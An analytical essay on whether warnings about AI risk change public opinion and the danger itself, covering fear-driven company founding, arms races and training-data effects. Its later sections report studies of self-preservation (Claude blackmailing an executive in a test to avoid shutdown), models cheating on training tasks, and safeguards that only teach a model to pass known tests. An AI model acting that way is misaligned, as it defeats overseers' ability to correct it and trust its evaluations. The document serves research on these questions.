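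Larger polls wouldn't solve everything, because the break-in at Hugging Face helped to produce the warnings. Coxon cited it in his thread, and without it he might have stayed at Anthropic, or resigned and attracted little notice. In the earlier equations for past alarms, advocacy is partly a response to the danger, and here one incident produced much of the advocacy within two months. Comparing only people who had heard the same warnings would therefore remove part of the incident's effect.

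In September the polling firm Opinium asked British adults about their use of AI, and LBC's *Nearly a quarter of Brits cool AI use after 'doomsday' warnings* reports that almost one in four said the warnings had made them use it less or stop. These answers don't establish that the warnings had this effect, because people often don't know why they do things, and some may not have cut back at all. AI companies' usage records could show whether Britons did cut back.

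#### A better test

Researchers would learn more from four kinds of period: those with an incident and a campaign, with only an incident, with only a campaign, and with neither. Let B, E, C and N be the average change in opinion in each, in that order. Then

Combined effect = B − E − C + N

is the part of the change that appears only when an incident and a campaign coincide. Suppose the share of people who name AI as a top issue rises by 8 points with both, 2 with an incident alone, 2 with a campaign alone and 1 with neither. The combined effect is 8 − 2 − 2 + 1 = 5 points. Supporters and critics of the campaign could each claim those five points, and both would be wrong, since neither the incident nor the campaign would have produced them alone.

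Filling the four groups is hard. An incident without a campaign might be one that a company discloses in a technical report and no advocate takes up. Campaigns without an incident are easier to find, but not all of them try to change beliefs about AI. *AI Money Went Looking for Kingmaker Power in the Midterms* (HR NEWS, 2026) cites an Intercept analysis which found that the two biggest networks of AI super PACs spent $50.7 million on the year's primaries. The public stayed wary of AI, but this is weak evidence about whether campaigns can change beliefs about it, because super PAC advertisements are mostly about candidates. Obsolete notes that the cryptocurrency industry's attacks in 2022 never mentioned cryptocurrency.

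Campaigners could create the comparison themselves. A group that plans to advertise in 40 cities could choose 20 at random and advertise there for several months before starting in the rest. A pollster would ask people in all 40 cities the same questions every week, such as how likely AI is to cause a catastrophe and how much AI matters to their vote. News of the next incident would reach all the cities on the same day. The change in answers in the cities without advertisements would estimate the effect of the incident and its ordinary news coverage, and any additional change in the other 20 would estimate what the campaign added. National television and social media would carry some of the campaign into every city, so the experiment would probably understate its effect. The polling would have to begin before anyone knew when the next incident would come.

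## Can warnings change the danger itself?

Campaigners' warnings may affect whether the next incident happens, but an advertising experiment like that assumes they don't. People who feared AI founded some of the companies that now lead the field, governments that hear about a rival's AI plans may speed up their own, and language models train on text that includes the warnings. Warnings also lead people to fix problems. All of these would be ordinary cause and effect, unlike the strong claim of constitution, which is that naming a danger is part of what makes it that danger.

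### Companies founded out of fear

An engineer who becomes convinced that AI could be disastrous may refuse to work on it, or she may decide that careful people should build it before careless ones do. If she starts a company, she needs impressive products to attract money and staff, and those products make her competitors hurry.

OpenAI's founders reasoned much like this in private. In his May 2015 email to Elon Musk, Sam Altman wrote that stopping AI was almost certainly impossible, so he thought it would be good for "someone other than Google to do it first". A month later he proposed a laboratory that would "create the first general AI" and put safety first. In its 2018 charter, OpenAI acknowledged the danger of this strategy and warned of "a competitive race without time for adequate safety precautions".

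Advocates had already helped DeepMind, the laboratory that Altman and Musk were worried about. Demis Hassabis met Peter Thiel, an early investor in DeepMind, through a conference run by Eliezer Yudkowsky's institute. In February 2023 Altman wrote on Twitter that Yudkowsky had "done more to accelerate AGI than anyone else". AGI, or artificial general intelligence, means AI that can do most of what people can. Altman was partly teasing a critic, but he gave specific reasons, including Yudkowsky's influence on the decision to start OpenAI.

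Dario Amodei and several colleagues left OpenAI and founded Anthropic in 2021, and Jaan Tallinn led its first large investment round. In *Core Views on AI Safety* (March 2023), Anthropic said it didn't want to speed up AI progress and had kept the first version of Claude for research in 2022 instead of releasing it. A month later, TechCrunch reported that Anthropic was telling investors that the companies with the best models in 2025 and 2026 would be "too far ahead for anyone to catch up". Thubron (2026) points out in *Anthropic says Claude learned to blackmail people from "evil" AI stories online* that Musk also warned about AI for years before he started xAI.

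The weakest part of the argument is the assumption that similar systems wouldn't have arrived anyway. Google researchers published the transformer, the design behind nearly all current language models, in 2017 for reasons unrelated to fear of extinction. By 2021 Google had a capable chatbot, LaMDA, which it didn't release to the public. OpenAI more clearly affected the timing. Within weeks of ChatGPT's release, Google's managers declared a "code red", and in February 2023 the company announced a rival product.

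Safety researchers may also have sped up the technology directly. In 2017 a group from OpenAI and DeepMind that included Amodei showed how to train AI systems on people's judgements of which behaviour was better. They wanted AI to do what people intended, but the method later helped make chatbots pleasant enough to sell. An acceleration of a year or two seems more plausible than one of a decade, though nobody can know how AI would have developed in the 2010s without OpenAI.

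Even a real acceleration might not have increased the danger overall. Suppose a dangerous system would have arrived after 15 years, with 100 people working on safety throughout. If the new companies shorten that to 12 years but double the number of safety researchers, the total safety work rises from 1,500 researcher-years to 2,400. But legislators would have three fewer years, which more researchers can't make up for.

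### Races between states

Stephen Cave and Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh of Cambridge described a similar problem for governments in *An AI Race for Strategic Advantage* (2018). They distinguished the risks of talking about a race from those of being in one. Talk of a race can make careful debate seem too slow, even if no rival is racing. A real race also encourages cutting corners on safety and makes conflict more likely.

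Whether talk can start a race depends on what governments want. In a simple example, two governments can each develop AI carefully or hurry. Each gets 4 if both are careful, 3 if it alone hurries, 2 if both hurry, and 0 if it is careful while the other hurries. If p is the chance that the other will hurry, care yields 4(1 − p) on average and hurrying yields 3(1 − p) + 2p, so care is better when p is below one third. An adviser who raises one government's estimate of p from 20% to 40% therefore starts a race, because that government now expects to do better by hurrying, and the other, seeing it hurry, has good reason to do the same.

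Now suppose that hurrying alone is worth 5, because the winner dominates the world. Hurrying is then better whatever p is, and the race happens even without the adviser. But governments act on what they *believe* the prize is worth. A writer who persuades them that AI will decide which country is most powerful may raise their estimate from 3 to 5 and remove their reason for restraint.

The atomic bomb is the best historical example. In 1939 Albert Einstein signed a letter warning President Roosevelt that Germany might build one, and fear of a German bomb drove many of the scientists who joined the Manhattan Project. Late in 1944 American investigators found documents showing that Germany was nowhere near having a bomb. The physicist Joseph Rotblat left the project when he learned this, but he was unusual, and the work continued. The warning was reasonable in 1939, but the response to it produced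 the first atomic bombs, and the Soviet Union had built its own by 1949.

Nathan Sears urged governments to protect humanity as a whole, and later studied why they seldom do. His 2023 doctoral thesis covers ten attempts to get a danger treated as a threat to all humanity, including nuclear weapons, the ozone hole, climate change and AI. He argues that such attempts tend to fail when the great powers can't agree on the danger because each sees it as a matter of national security. In 1946, for example, the United States proposed putting atomic energy under an international authority. The Soviet Union wouldn't accept inspections while only the United States had the bomb, and the United States wouldn't give up its bombs first.

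This pattern is persuasive, but rivalry could produce both the nationalist language and the failure, in which case better language would change little. Ten varied cases can't show whether the language or the rivalry caused the failures. Sears's definition of failure also includes not dealing with the threat, so it is partly true by definition that failure leaves humanity less safe.

#### The dispute over *Situational Awareness*

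Leopold Aschenbrenner's essay *Situational Awareness*, published in June 2024, brought this argument to AI. He thought AGI by 2027 was plausible, expected the US government to take over its development, and argued that America had to stay ahead of China. Critics accused him of helping to create the race he claimed to predict. They said that he made cooperation look naive by calling a national project inevitable, and that he hardly considered a pause.

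Aschenbrenner's case for a lead is partly about safety. He argued that with a lead of one or two years, the United States could spend an extra six months making sure that a superhuman system was under control, but that it couldn't with a lead of two months. This assumes that the control problem can be solved in months and that the leader would actually stop to solve it. The Manhattan Project is a discouraging precedent for the second assumption.

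Five months after the essay appeared, a congressional commission on China recommended a "Manhattan Project-like program" to reach AGI first. The timing is suggestive, and Aschenbrenner may have sped up the race or narrowed the options that officials considered, but the rivalry was older than his essay. China had announced in 2017 that it aimed to lead the world in AI by 2030, and the United States had restricted exports of advanced AI chips to China in October 2022.

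Khlaaf and Myers West argue that talk of an AI race can increase the danger even if it doesn't speed up research. They think such talk persuades governments to put AI into military systems before it meets the safety standards that engineers developed for nuclear power during an earlier arms race. An unreliable system could then misidentify a target, or an adversary could exploit its flaws. Khlaaf and Myers West support this with history and argument but don't measure how far any standard has fallen.

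### Stories about dangerous AI as training data

The third route is through the enormous amount of writing used to train a language model, some of which describes AI systems that deceive people or refuse to be switched off. The model may learn that this is how an AI behaves, keep the tendency through later training, and act on it when somebody gives it real power. Researchers call this self-fulfilling misalignment, where "misalignment" means behaviour that conflicts with what the developers intended.

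Tice, Radmard and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Pretraining*, tested the early steps. They compared models that are small by current standards, each with 6.9 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model) and trained on about 550 billion tokens (pieces of words). One model trained on ordinary web text, and another on the same kind of text with most discussion of AI filtered out. Other models trained on the ordinary text plus invented articles, stories and papers in which AI systems behaved badly or well. When the researchers added these documents throughout training, they made up about 1% of the text.

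The models then answered questions about imaginary situations, such as whether to make a successor loyal to its developers or secretly loyal to the model itself. Each question had one good and one bad answer. The table shows how often the models chose the bad one before and after further training to follow instructions and behave safely.

| Text about AI | Bad answers before later training | Bad answers after |
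|---|---|---|
| Ordinary web text | 45% | 35% |
| Mostly filtered out | 31% | 31% |
| Bad behaviour added throughout | 51% | 27% |
| Bad behaviour added only at the end | 74% | 46% |
| Good behaviour added throughout | 9% | 13% |
| Good behaviour added only at the end | 1% | 15% |

The text clearly affected the answers, but the rise from 45% to 51% is weak evidence of danger. A model that picked at random would choose the bad answer half the time, so both figures are close to chance. The 74% is more convincing. The rate also rose, from 40% to 68%, on textbook questions for which the researchers had written no matching documents.

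Later training didn't simply erase these effects. The model shown bad behaviour at the end stayed worse than the ordinary one, while the model shown it throughout ended up better, perhaps because it had learned to recognise misbehaviour and could then learn to avoid it. Tice and colleagues trained each version only once, and their error bars cover only different wordings of the questions, so part of any difference could be luck.

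We also cannot attribute the filtered model's lower score to the absence of warnings, because the filter removed science fiction, news about AI, and neutral and cheerful discussion along with safety papers. The added text was also far more than any campaigner could supply: about 5.5 billion tokens, or roughly 42,000 books of 100,000 words each.

#### Larger models and realistic tests

OpenAI's *How far does alignment midtraining generalize?* describes a March 2026 attempt to repeat the effect with a model about the size of the company's o4-mini. The researchers trained one copy on 230,000 of the documents about good behaviour, another on the same number about bad behaviour, and a third on neither. They then trained all three to reason about mathematics and code, without safety training, which could have hidden any difference between them.

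On questions like those in the smaller experiment, the copies differed in the expected direction, but by less. On most tests of ordinary conversation, the two copies that had seen extra documents scored about the same. When the models acted as agents, for example in tests of whether they would cheat on impossible coding problems, the average scores of the three copies were indistinguishable. On some tests, the copy trained on bad behaviour did better than the one trained on good behaviour, which OpenAI couldn't fully explain. The effect may need more training text, but the experiment suggests that it fades as the tests become more realistic.

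Anthropic drew a more worrying conclusion from a fictional test in which Claude could blackmail an executive to avoid being shut down. The Indian Express' *Anthropic says internet posts about ‘Evil AI’ behind Claude’s blackmail threats* reports that the company believed "the original source" of the behaviour was text portraying AI as evil. Musk replied, "So it was Yud's fault?", meaning Yudkowsky, then added, "Maybe me too."

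Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (2026) are more cautious in *Teaching Claude Why*. They mostly blame gaps in Anthropic's safety training, which had hardly covered AI acting as an agent. They think Claude fell back on what it had learned from its original training text, most likely including science fiction. In a related test, it misbehaved more when the AI in the scenario had a name other than Claude. Training on documents about Anthropic's principles, together with stories about admirable AI, cut the blackmail rate from 65% to 19%. In a separate experiment, the benefits of such documents lasted through further training. The drop in blackmail shows that good stories help, but Kutasov and colleagues didn't test the effect of removing bad ones, so it doesn't show that bad stories caused the problem.

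*Alignment midtraining for animals* (2026) summarises another Anthropic experiment, in which MacDiarmid and colleagues studied models that learned to cheat on their training tasks and then began to misbehave in other ways. Documents that broke the association between cheating and being a bad AI stopped the misbehaviour from spreading. This suggests that how people write about misbehaviour could matter as much as how often they do.

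AI Futures Project has an obvious interest in this question because it writes warnings itself, including *AI 2027*, a scenario of AI disaster from which Tice and colleagues took one of their test questions. Its *We aren't worried about misalignment as self-fulfilling prophecy* accepts that the effect can happen, but argues that it usually requires very prominent text and little corrective training afterwards. The group calls its own writing "a drop in the ocean". That is probably true of any one author, but thousands of authors could still have an effect together.

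*Anthropic's focus on hyperstition*, whose title refers to the idea that a belief can make itself true, quotes Dario Amodei calling doomerism "both a false and self-fulfilling belief". In his essay, those words refer to the belief that doom is inevitable, which could come true simply because people gave up. He also raises the separate problem of science fiction in the training data, but filtering that data wouldn't keep engineers from despairing.

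### Warnings that make things safer

Warnings can also reduce a danger if someone able to act believes them and adopts a safeguard that works. The ozone layer is a much clearer example of this than the Y2K computer repairs, which are disputed because nobody knows how much would have failed without them.

In 1974 the chemists Mario Molina and Sherwood Rowland warned that gases in spray cans and refrigerators would damage the ozone layer, which protects living things from ultraviolet light. Manufacturers disputed this for years. British scientists reported severe thinning over Antarctica in 1985, and governments agreed to restrict the gases in 1987. Atmospheric levels of the main ones later began to fall, which scientists could measure independently of campaigners. A NASA-led team calculated in 2009 that without restrictions about two thirds of the world's ozone would have been lost by 2065.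 That figure comes from a model, but the model's chemistry is well tested.

Rival powers have sometimes responded to a warning together. In the 1980s, American and Soviet scientists calculated that smoke from a nuclear war could darken the sky and ruin harvests around the world. Mikhail Gorbachev later said that this "nuclear winter" research encouraged him to pursue disarmament. The world's nuclear stockpile has fallen from about 70,000 warheads in 1986 to about 12,000. The Soviet Union's economic troubles and collapse probably mattered more, but Gorbachev's account is evidence that a warning about a threat to humanity can influence a leader during an arms race.

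With AI, the best-documented responses are inside companies. Anthropic changed its safety training after finding in tests that Claude would resort to blackmail, and Kutasov and colleagues report that Claude Opus 4.5 never did so in the same tests. OpenAI delayed the full release of GPT-2 for nine months in 2019 because it feared misuse, and spent about six months testing GPT-4 before releasing it in 2023. Its training pauses in 2026 followed an incident, though earlier warnings may have made people readier to stop.

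A delay reduces the danger only if somebody uses the time well and competitors don't use it to catch up. When Anthropic delayed Claude's release in 2022, OpenAI released ChatGPT first.

A safeguard can also improve a model's test results without removing the danger. Kutasov and colleagues first trained Claude on about 10,000 examples in which an AI declined to misbehave in situations very like the test. Misbehaviour fell only from 22% to 15%. Adding reasons for good conduct reduced it to about 3%. But Claude Sonnet 4.5, whose training included situations resembling the test, still misbehaved in unfamiliar situations much more often than Opus 4.5, even though it almost never resorted to blackmail. A company that looked only at the blackmail score would have thought the two models were about equally safe.

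Kutasov and colleagues found a better method, which was to train Claude on conversations in which a *person* faced an ethical dilemma and the AI gave thoughtful advice. This matched the best results from training on test-like situations with about a twenty-eighth of the text, and the model also did better in a broader assessment. The original warning was therefore useful, but only because the researchers treated blackmail as a symptom of a wider problem.

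Khlaaf and Myers West are sceptical of such reassurance. They argue that AI companies have borrowed terms such as "safety case" from engineering without the strict requirements behind them. An official who hears that a model has passed its safety tests may then approve it for a use in which nobody has shown it to be safe. A safeguard created in response to a warning would then have made an accident more likely.

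### When danger and advocacy affect each other

In the equations for past alarms, advocacy responded to the danger, but the danger didn't respond to advocacy. To allow for that, we can add a second relationship:

T = τ + λA

Here τ is how large the danger would be if nobody campaigned about it. The effect of advocacy on the danger is λ, which is positive if warnings make things worse and negative if they make things safer. If advocates respond only to the danger (A = δT), then substituting gives:

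T = τ / (1 − λδ)

If τ is 10 and δ is 0.8, as before, the danger ends up at about 16.7 when λ is 0.5 and about 7.1 when λ is −0.5. A historian who later measured 7.1 might accuse the advocates of exaggerating when they warned of 10, although their warnings were the reason the danger fell. If the measurement were 16.7, the historian might praise the advocates' foresight without realising that they had caused part of what they predicted.

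Advocacy can therefore also shape belief indirectly, by changing the danger. With the earlier values, one more unit of advocacy raises belief by 0.2 directly (γ). If λ is −0.5, it also reduces the danger by 0.5, which lowers belief by 0.25 (β is 0.5) because people see fewer accidents. The total effect is −0.05, so the public ends up slightly less worried even though every warning persuaded people. A researcher who holds the danger constant will correctly find the direct effect of 0.2 but miss the indirect effect.

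For AI, λ is probably not a single number. A warning that leads a company to test for blackmail can reduce one danger, while a warning about China can lead a government to skip a different test.

### What an experiment could settle

Only the training-data route allows an experiment on nearly the whole chain, because researchers can give otherwise identical models different text. Each full run by Tice and colleagues used about 20,000 hours of computing time on Nvidia H100 chips, which would cost around $40,000 at $2 an hour. A more direct test would train four sets of models, with several models in each. The training data would exclude only warnings by campaigners and safety researchers for the first set, only fiction for the second, both for the third and neither for the fourth. All the models would then receive a leading company's usual safety training. If the models trained without the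 warnings behaved no better as agents, campaigners could stop worrying about this route, at least for models of that size.

Researchers can test individual steps in how warnings affect states. In a war game, they could randomly assign officials briefings that describe AI as either a race or a shared danger, and record who cuts safety tests. But real governments watch each other for years, and researchers can't randomly choose which great powers are exposed to *Situational Awareness*. The effect of warnings on the founding of companies is even harder to test, so historians have to rely on emails, dates and comparisons with firms whose founders didn't fear AI.

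Researchers can test safeguards more easily. Outside testers could divide their tests at random into two halves and tell the company its results on only one. After the company made its fixes, the testers would run both halves again. If misbehaviour fell equally on both, the warning would have made the model safer in general, whereas a fall only on the disclosed half would mean the company had learned to pass those tests.
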